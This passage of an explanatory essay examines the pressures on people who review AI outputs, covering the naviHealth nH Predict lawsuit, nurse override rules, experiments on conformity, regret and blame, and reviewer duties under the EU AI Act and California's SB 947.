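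An employer can also require the extra effort for accepting, or for both choices. The table shows each arrangement with the extra effort set at 3 units.

| Who does the extra work | Reviewer accepts up to a p of | Effect on the record |
|---|---:|---|
| Nobody | 0.29 | None |
| Only people who override | 0.50 | Some cases that called for an override appear as agreement |
| Only people who accept | 0.07 | Some cases that called for acceptance appear as overrides |
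| Everyone | 0.29 | None |

Making accepting harder than overriding may lead reviewers to check more carefully, but it also gives someone in a hurry a reason to reject good outputs. Requiring equal effort for both would remove the incentive to choose either one. In the greenhouse gas task, for example, everyone could type the value they found in the table, whether or not it matched the AI's. This would slow down every review, including the easy ones, and a reviewer who didn't want to check could still copy the AI's figure.

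## How do managers and colleagues treat a worker who overrides?

Other people are part of what makes overriding difficult. Even if accepting and overriding take the same number of clicks, an override may break a manager's target or make the reviewer look obstructive or incompetent. But reviewers can also feel pressure to override, because someone who always accepts the software's output may seem to have no judgement of their own.

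### The reported target at naviHealth

Many members of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, are covered through private plans called Medicare Advantage. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing facility, the plan decides how long to keep paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans. Its tool nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay.

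In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. STAT based this on internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. Patients and their families sued that November. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care. The complaint cites STAT for both the target and the punishments, so it doesn't independently confirm STAT's reporting.

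On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. For 100 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, staff could go over by 20 days in total. If the tool's predictions were too long as often as they were too short, the early and late discharges would roughly cancel out, and staff could meet the target while using their own judgement. But if patients needed two days more than predicted on average, they would need 200 extra days in total, and staff could approve only 20 of those days without missing the target.

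UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the target and the discipline but gives no other account of how managers judged staff. The company described its process in February, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It said that naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to a physician. Only physicians issue denials, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help choose when to review a patient's stay, though they make the final choice of dates.

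The company's reply may be accurate about who makes the denial, but a target could influence the case earlier. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. If managers held extra days against coordinators, referral would become the safer choice. Even if the physician then judged every case independently, the prediction would still have influenced which patients faced a possible denial.

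The company also argued that it should not have to hand over coordinators' performance measures because coordinators can't deny care, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. On 9 March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care. The court refused the plaintiffs' wider request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The order does not decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

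| Claim | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers set a 1% target | Allege it, citing STAT | Denies it | No finding |
| Managers disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from predictions | Allege it, citing STAT | Denies it | No finding, but ordered the company to produce records |
| nH Predict decides coverage | Allege it | Denies it | Left the question for later |
| Coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and help set review dates | Allege a much larger role | States this itself | No finding |

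A judge had earlier dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In its *Minute Entry* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the insurer Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. Potter, a critic of the industry, treats internal documents as proof of the target and the threat of discipline, but UnitedHealth still disputes both.

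The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. UnitedHealth denies it. Potter explains that the plaintiffs base the figure on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The figure therefore can't show how often staff would have been right to depart from the tool.

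### Nurses who need permission

Nurses have described a more open form of control, in which the rules allow an override only if a superior agrees. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the experience of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An AI alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. Beebe said that overriding it required a doctor's approval, and that a nurse who turned out to be wrong could face discipline. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis.

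This is one nurse's account, and Beebe also represented a nurses' union at the hospital. The same article reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by another union body, National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Only about 85 nurses reported needing permission, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the survey shows that such rules exist but not how common they are.

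A hospital could defend a rule like this because sepsis can kill within hours, and a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. But a nurse who draws the blood despite disagreeing leaves the same record as one who agreed. Asking permission also means telling a superior, perhaps during a busy shift, that the hospital's software is wrong. If the nurse turns out to be mistaken, the superior knows about it, while a nurse who acts on a false alert has only followed the protocol.

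### Conformity without a boss in the room

People may also give way because they think the system knows better, which psychologists distinguish from giving way to avoid disapproval. Wanting to avoid disapproval accounted for much of the conformity in Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

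Liel and Zalmanson (2020), in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, tested conformity to an algorithm instead of a group. They gave online workers simple visual tasks with plainly wrong recommendations, which some workers accepted. No colleague was there to disapprove, so the simplest explanation is that these workers trusted the algorithm more than what they saw. However, online workers depend on the client to approve their work, so some may have assumed that the recommended answer was the one the client wanted.

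An employer would need to know why a reviewer accepts the system's output. Privacy should help a reviewer who sees an error but fears looking foolish, but it will do little for one who has concluded that the system must be right.

### Whom people regret relying on

Fear of regret is another reason to do what everyone else does, since a bad result feels worse when you could easily have followed the usual practice. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee has to write a market analysis and can ask either a senior analyst or an AI tool for help. Before choosing, the employee notices whether their colleagues, or in some versions their boss, usually ask the analyst or the AI. In every version the client dislikes the finished report. Participants read what the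 employee had chosen, rather than choosing for themselves, and then rated their regret on a five-point scale.

On average, going against the usual practice raised regret by 0.25 points, while using AI raised it by 0.89. Whether the practice was the boss's or the colleagues' made no significant difference. Combining the results for bosses and colleagues shows a large asymmetry in the effect of going against the usual practice, which the average hides.

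| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask the AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Employee asked the AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

People who used AI against the norm reported about 0.4 points more regret than those who used it in line with the norm. But people who asked a human when everyone else used AI reported hardly any more regret than those who asked a human when that was the norm. People who asked a human against the norm are the closest match in this experiment to workers who override AI, so the experiment gives little reason to think that regret stops people from rejecting AI, even where colleagues rely on it.

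This scenario only loosely matches an override, though, because the employee who avoids the AI can point to a senior analyst's advice, whereas a reviewer who overrides an output often has only their own judgement. Kornowicz and colleagues also note that earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, which included medical decisions, found the opposite pattern, with the norm mattering more than the use of AI. Results about regret over a market report may therefore not apply to regret over a missed case of sepsis.

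### When agreeing looks bad

Some workers worry more about being seen to agree with AI. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,000 people in a range of occupations about AI at work, and 69% mentioned the social stigma that can come with using it. One fact-checker told nobody about their methods because they knew how a lot of people felt about AI. Those who mentioned stigma had not necessarily experienced it, and most of these people were describing tools they chose to use, not outputs their employer had asked them to review.

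Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this worry in a real job. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "oven". One later withdrew their data. For each image, the worker first chose a category and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. No worker was as accurate alone.

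The job paid $10, and about 30% of the workers would be invited back for $20, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for a random two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same AI-assisted task.

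| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. For the workers whose switching was hidden, Almog simulated rejecting a random 14% of the recommendations they had followed. This lowered their average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible group gained. Making switching visible therefore had about the same effect on workers' gains as rejecting some of the AI's advice at random.

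In Almog's model, the evaluator penalizes a worker for switching to the AI's answer, the reverse of a penalty for overriding. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker judged only on accuracy should switch whenever p is below κ. If the evaluator also deducts λ for each switch, measured in units of accuracy, the worker should switch only when p is below κ − λ.

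To test whether the worry was justified, Almog rehired workers to evaluate the profiles of other returning workers. The evaluators earned more if they favoured people who went on to be accurate. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each additional point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. Switching to the AI's answer three more times therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one more answer wrong.

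If λ is 0.36 and κ is 0.85, the limit falls to 0.49. A worker who was 60% sure of their own answer would score best by keeping it, even though the AI was more likely to be right. The workers reacted much less strongly than that, perhaps because they could only guess at the penalty. These evaluators were fellow workers, so the 0.36 does not measure how the specialist scored anyone.

The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let each of them choose whether a sentence in their public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence rose from 11.9% to 25.8% when the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog had reminded this group that heavy use of AI might concern future employers, which may account for some of the increase. Effort remained the most popular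 choice.

The specialist in this experiment could see when workers changed their answers after the AI's recommendation. A worker who picked "bear" before the AI recommended "bear" did not count as relying on it. An office that shows reviewers the AI's output straight away has no record of such changes, so its reviewers may feel less exposed when they agree. The experiment is strong evidence that people will override correct advice to protect their image, but the size of the effect probably depends on how clearly the software shows that they changed their answers to follow the AI.

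### Which way the pressure runs

When a reviewer and a system disagree, the reviewer either gives way or holds out, so a manager can read the same log as evidence of too much dependence or too much stubbornness. Which of these the manager treats as a fault probably matters more than how often the reviewer overrides. According to allegations against naviHealth, staff risked their jobs by departing from the prediction. On Upwork, workers expected to be marked down for following the AI.

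Whether people have to use the system also seems to matter. A nurse who ignores a compulsory alert breaks a rule, whereas a freelancer who relies on optional advice may appear to need help. The pressure to avoid AI is probably greatest among people who sell their own judgement. In a study by Yang and colleagues that Almog cites, physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Workers may instead face pressure to follow the AI when an override is expensive for their employer, as when an insurer has to pay for an extra week in a nursing facility.

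These conditions are inferred from scattered cases, since none of this research varied them within a single study. Both pressures can also exist in the same workplace. For example, a hospital doctor might feel obliged to follow a sepsis alert and embarrassed to admit asking a chatbot about the same patient.

Embarrassment about agreeing with an AI can also make workers override it more often without improving oversight. Workers on Upwork rejected 36% of the recommendations they disagreed with when their choices were hidden and 44% when their choices were visible, but they were less accurate when their choices were visible.

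### Making an override safe

Employers could protect overrides by dropping any target for agreement with the system and promising not to discipline a reviewer for an override made in good faith. A hospital could let a second nurse confirm a colleague's doubt about an alert, with a doctor reviewing the case afterwards, so that the first nurse would not have to interrupt a superior first. Such rules would also have to protect agreement, because otherwise a reviewer might override good outputs to show independence.

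Reassuring workers may not be enough to stop them from avoiding AI. In one version of Almog's experiment, workers learned that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork. Almog had expected this to ease their worry, but they avoided the AI just as much as the other workers whose switching was visible. Some said the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

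Limiting what managers see looks more promising, since workers followed the AI more often, and did better, when the specialist saw only their accuracy. An employer could withhold how often each person agrees with the AI from whoever decides on pay and promotion. Managers could instead receive pooled figures, for example that 20 reviewers together overrode or doubted 60 of 400 outputs of a certain type. That would give them enough information to have the system checked without showing them who disagreed with it.

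Pooling overrides into a team total has drawbacks. In a team of three, a manager can easily guess who objected. The total also hides a reviewer who approves everything unread, so someone outside the line of management would still need to see individual records. Almog tested privacy only for workers who were afraid to agree. Asch's results with private answers suggest that privacy would also help people who are afraid to disagree, but his participants faced a group, not a manager with a target.

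Aviation has long had no-blame rules. If a plane is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable near the runway, airline rules generally require the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away, a maneuver called a go-around. They don't need anyone's permission to do this. Many airlines also promise not to punish pilots for going around, because it uses extra fuel and time and can feel like admitting to a poor approach.

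Pilots nevertheless rarely abandon a landing when they should. In the final report of its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), the Flight Safety Foundation said that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. It found that many pilots and managers thought the criteria for a stable approach were unrealistic, and that managers did little when crews ignored them. Most unstable approaches also end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that carrying on works. A reviewer who lets doubtful AI outputs through will usually learn the same thing if the system is right most of the time.

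No-blame rules may still help, since the 3% figure doesn't show what pilots would do without them. But it suggests that removing the punishment for abandoning an approach has limited effect when pilots face no consequences for continuing one. Airlines can at least measure the problem, because flight recorders capture speed and height, which lets analysts count the approaches that pilots should have abandoned. An employer that counts only overrides doesn't know how many outputs its reviewers should have overridden, so it can't tell whether a promise of no blame has changed what they let through.

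## Who is blamed when a reviewer agrees or disagrees with an AI?

An employer can promise not to punish honest overrides, but that promise doesn't bind a patient who sues, a licensing board or a newspaper. These outsiders usually hear about a decision only after it has caused harm, so they see far more bad outcomes than good ones.

| Reviewer's decision | AI's output | Who bears the loss | What the reviewer can expect |
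|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Right | Nobody | No attention |
| Accept | Wrong | The patient, applicant or customer, and the organisation if it pays compensation | Blame for missing the error, though the system made it too |
| Override | Wrong | Nobody, apart from the reviewer's own time | Little credit, because the harm never happened |
| Override | Right | The patient, applicant or customer, and the organisation if it pays compensation | Blame for ignoring good advice that is still in the log |

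A doctor who overrides a dangerous dose recommended by an AI has done what oversight is for, but this will not lead to a lawsuit that would show it. Lawsuits arise when the doctor's decision is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following an incorrect recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

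Most of the evidence about blame comes from experiments with invented cases, because real cases are only beginning to appear. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol cited in the same review.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, in a "moral crumple zone" the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

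Reviewers can end up being blamed for an automated system's mistakes without anyone planning it. Elish argues that one air accident was caused mainly by the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be said to have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI review with the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. People blame the nurse whose job is to check the chatbot for not catching the mistake.

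Elish's term "crumple zone" fits better when the blamed reviewer had little chance of preventing the harm, as with the Robodebt staff who had to validate debt notices under targets that put volume first. It fits less well for the Greek teachers who left a wrong mark uncorrected, because they had a list beside them showing which answers were right, and nobody rushed or overruled them.

Experiments suggest that people tend to hold the human responsible when it is unclear whether the human or the AI made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting qualified loan applicants from a legally protected group. The team consisted of either two employees or an employee and an AI system, and nothing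 in the story showed which member was at fault.

Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the teammate was an AI rather than a human. In the study with the largest difference, the averages were 65.6 with an AI and 51.4 with a human. The effect appeared even when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person, so the person must have exercised judgement.

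The studies were not preregistered, and sharing a task with an AI differs somewhat from approving its output. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes other research with mixed results. In a study by Awad and colleagues, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred. In another, by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more. Whether people blame the human or the machine seems to depend heavily on the comparison they are asked to make.

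### A missed bleed that the AI had found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors judge a radiologist who misses something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which was published in the journal NEJM AI the same year. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain; in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

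The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The radiologist made the same mistake in each, but the versions differed in whether an AI was involved, what it had found, and whether jurors learned its error rate. These are four of the results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---:|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
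| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often it does so | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

When the radiologist and the AI were both wrong, their agreement did little to reduce the blame on the radiologist. The fall from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 300 people. Disagreeing with an AI that was right had a much larger effect, increasing the blame on the radiologist.

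The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and 20 of those patients have a bleed, the rate is 2%. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they learn about its errors. But the 33% figure is for a radiologist who agreed with the AI.

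Whether accepting the AI's output is the safer choice depends on what the output is. Suppose the AI flags a scan and the radiologist thinks there is only a 10% chance of a bleed. If they override the flag, they run a 10% risk of the mistake that jurors judged most harshly. If they accept it, the likely result is an unnecessary follow-up scan, which is much less likely to end in court.

If the AI clears the scan and the radiologist again thinks there is a 10% chance of a bleed, accepting the all-clear carries a 10% risk of a missed bleed, for which half of the jurors would still blame the radiologist. Overriding it leads only to another scan. It is therefore legally safer to accept the flag and override the all-clear, because both lead to more testing. Grayson Baird, a coauthor, made a similar point about flags in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability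 perception*, saying that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

The same team's follow-up experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, suggests that radiologists are blamed less for wrongly overriding an AI if they first read the scan without it. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who decided there was no bleed, although the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, they read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

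The two versions differ in the number of readings and in whether the first was done without the AI, so the experiment can't show which difference influenced the jurors. A hospital that wanted the protection would have to pay for an extra reading of every scan, since nobody knows in advance which scans will lead to lawsuits. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether two readings reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

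### Taking or rejecting the AI's treatment advice

Treatment decisions are harder to judge than a missed bleed, because a reasonable choice can still harm the patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked American adults about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient came to harm in every version.

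Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. About 2,000 people took part in March 2020, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks and met the other criteria. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

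| AI recommended | Physician | Dose given | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The physician in the last row scored badly partly for overriding the AI and partly for giving an unusual dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020, physicians scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended.

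In 2023 the advantage of agreeing with the AI was only 0.42 points, and the advantage of choosing the standard dose was 0.29. The four ratings were in the same order as before, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues call their study a successful replication, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI had shrunk by about two-thirds. The two studies used different recruitment panels and slightly different questions, so public opinion may not have changed that much.

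A physician is clearly safer accepting the AI's recommendation when it is the usual treatment. If the AI recommends something unusual, a physician who overrides it is at least following standard practice. Even so, jurors in 2020 slightly preferred the physician who accepted the unusual advice, but in 2023 they rated the two choices about equally.

Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The physicians were generally more lenient than the American public. They rated a colleague who accepted the AI's advice at about 6 whichever dose it recommended, and gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to one who rejected standard advice. Fellow professionals may well judge a German doctor more sympathetically, but the doctor still seems safer agreeing with the AI when its advice is standard.

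These ratings apply only after a patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician should also consider how likely the harm is. If a physician is almost certain that the standard dose would injure this patient, the extra protection is a poor reason to accept that dose.

### What the hospital gains from a reviewer

Employers face blame too, which may affect how they present their reviewers. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would respond to a hospital after a medical error. In the first study, with about 300 people, the hospital's average responsibility rating was 5.80 when AI had acted alone, 5.10 when a physician and AI had worked together, and 4.67 when a physician had acted alone.

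The second study, with about 600 people, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. Only the form called interactive collaboration clearly reduced how responsible participants held the hospital, to 4.87, close to the 4.82 for a physician alone. The other two forms scored 5.38 and 5.68, not statistically different from the 5.59 for AI alone. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, reactions improved when people saw the physician as actively collaborating with the AI rather than simply relying on it.

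People's stated likelihood of taking legal action was also lower with interactive collaboration (4.09 versus 4.62), but that difference could be due to chance. Still, a hospital that adds a physician only to approve the AI's output probably won't find the public much more forgiving.

The researchers did not ask how much people blamed the physician. People may have shifted some of the hospital's responsibility to the physician who had worked closely with the AI, making the physician a crumple zone for the hospital, or they may have thought the hospital had been more careful, without blaming anyone else more. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking participants to rate the responsibility of the hospital, the physician and the AI's developer separately.

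### Does written doubt protect its author?

Some physicians worry about how they would explain a disagreement with AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician asked how doctors would defend themselves in court if something went wrong. Another expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

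Sokol recommends that clinicians record their reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation, and that they give reasons beyond the fact that the AI made it. Suppose a radiologist overrides an AI warning and writes: "Looked again at the flagged area. Unchanged since the scan in March." If the patient later turns out to have a tumour, the note shows that the radiologist considered the warning and had a reason to dismiss it, whereas the log alone would show only that the radiologist rejected a correct warning.

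Noting doubt while accepting the output is riskier. If the radiologist writes "not sure about this one" but approves the output, the patient's lawyer can argue that the radiologist saw the danger and did nothing. The same note would look much better if the radiologist had also referred the scan to a colleague. So what reviewers do next probably matters more than whether they express doubt, and a form that records doubt without offering a referral may make them easier to blame than if they had written nothing.

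Recording doubt protected subpostmasters in the Horizon litigation, because the judge did not treat the accounts for a period as settled if the subpostmaster had reported a dispute. But the subpostmasters were defending themselves against a debt, whereas a radiologist has to answer to an injured patient. None of the jury experiments above tested a written note of doubt, though researchers could easily do so by adding a sentence to the same invented cases.

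Recorded doubts can also become evidence against an employer. If 30 nurses mark the same kind of alert as doubtful and the hospital does nothing, it can hardly blame another nurse for trusting such an alert. This would move the blame towards the people who could have fixed the system, but it may also make a cautious legal department reluctant to collect the doubts.

### What the law requires

Legislators could settle some of this by saying what a reviewer must do and what the record must contain. The table compares the British test of meaningful human involvement with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and SB 947, a new California law on automated employment decisions.

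| Rule | Would a bare approval click satisfy it? | Does it require the reviewer's doubt to be recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| British test of meaningful involvement | No, if the reviewer never really considered the case | No, the test concerns the reviewer's influence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, because the article concerns what the system lets a reviewer do | No |
| California's SB 947 | No, if the employer relied primarily on the system | No, but the employer can't use an output it can't corroborate |

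### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. In the Act as adopted in 2024, it requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
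- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

A reviewer can have these abilities without using them. Suppose a recruitment tool displays a warning about over-reliance and has a working override button, but a recruiter approves 500 rejections in ten minutes. The provider could argue that it had complied with Article 14. Article 26 separately requires the recruiter's employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum time per case.

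The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but doesn't list a reviewer's doubts among those events. Its rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't require them to record how certain they were.

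None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment to the Act postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

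In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from the design of the task and working conditions. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time reviewers have and whether they get into trouble for disagreeing.

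Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators can enforce awareness of automation bias. If a reviewer approves a wrong output, the mistake doesn't show whether they forgot about the bias or remembered it and were wrong anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and employers should be accountable. This seems right to me, because a rule about working conditions, such as how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour, would be easier to check than a rule about the reviewer's state of mind.

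The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight challenges common assumptions about how well people can monitor automated decisions, including the assumption that a person with formal authority to intervene will do so when necessary. An organisation chart of the Polish employment offices would have shown effective oversight regardless of what local managers told their advisors about intervening.

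Reviewers may feel less responsible when they have no real alternative to approval. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from, though they could also reject everything. The last emergency always ended in a crash. After it, people with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

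Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues regard the option to reject every action as a pseudo-choice, and agree with earlier work arguing that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the AI Act. An office where reviewers can only press "approve" or leave the case unfinished gives them much the same choice. If the output is wrong, the office can blame a reviewer who had little real control over it.

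### California's SB 947

Under California's SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

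Suppose a warehouse's software gives a worker a low productivity score and recommends dismissal. To corroborate that output, the manager has to use the data behind the score or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. Just clicking "approve" is not enough. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the manager concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.

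SB 947 gives a reviewer who can't find support for an output a legal reason to stop the decision, even if they can't show that the output is wrong. In many of the systems described earlier, reviewers who can't show this end up accepting the output.

But the law lets the reviewer rely on the same data as the software. If the worker's faulty scanner missed half of the parcels, the manager could check the scanner's records, find the same low count, and conclude that the score was right without having gained any new evidence. Talking to the worker or a colleague might reveal the fault, but the law allows such interviews and doesn't require them.

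The statute doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might argue that the manager made the decision and the software only assisted, in which case the duty to corroborate would not apply. The manager's click could then be used as evidence of human judgement, even if the manager had never looked beyond the score. But once someone has shown that an automated system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

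An employer must give a dismissed worker written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system, and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice doesn't have to include what evidence the reviewer used or how sure they were. The worker can ask for a description of their own data that the system used, which might expose the broken scanner, but has no similar legal right to the reviewer's notes.

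The law also doesn't explicitly protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate an output. It forbids retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under it, complain of a violation or help to enforce it. A court might decide that a manager who blocks an unsupported dismissal is helping to enforce the law, but the manager can't be certain of that when deciding whether to object.

SB 947 does not explicitly require employers to keep records of the review. Before the governor signed it, a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, advised that employers might need to keep records of the system's inputs and outputs and of the human review. Since employers carry the burden of proof, many will probably do so. But their lawyers will want the records to show that the reviewer found support for the output, and a note saying "I wasn't sure" would weaken that evidence.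 The law may therefore encourage employers to design forms with no place to record doubt, unless they have another reason to ask about it.

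## How can a reviewer record doubt, and what is the record worth?

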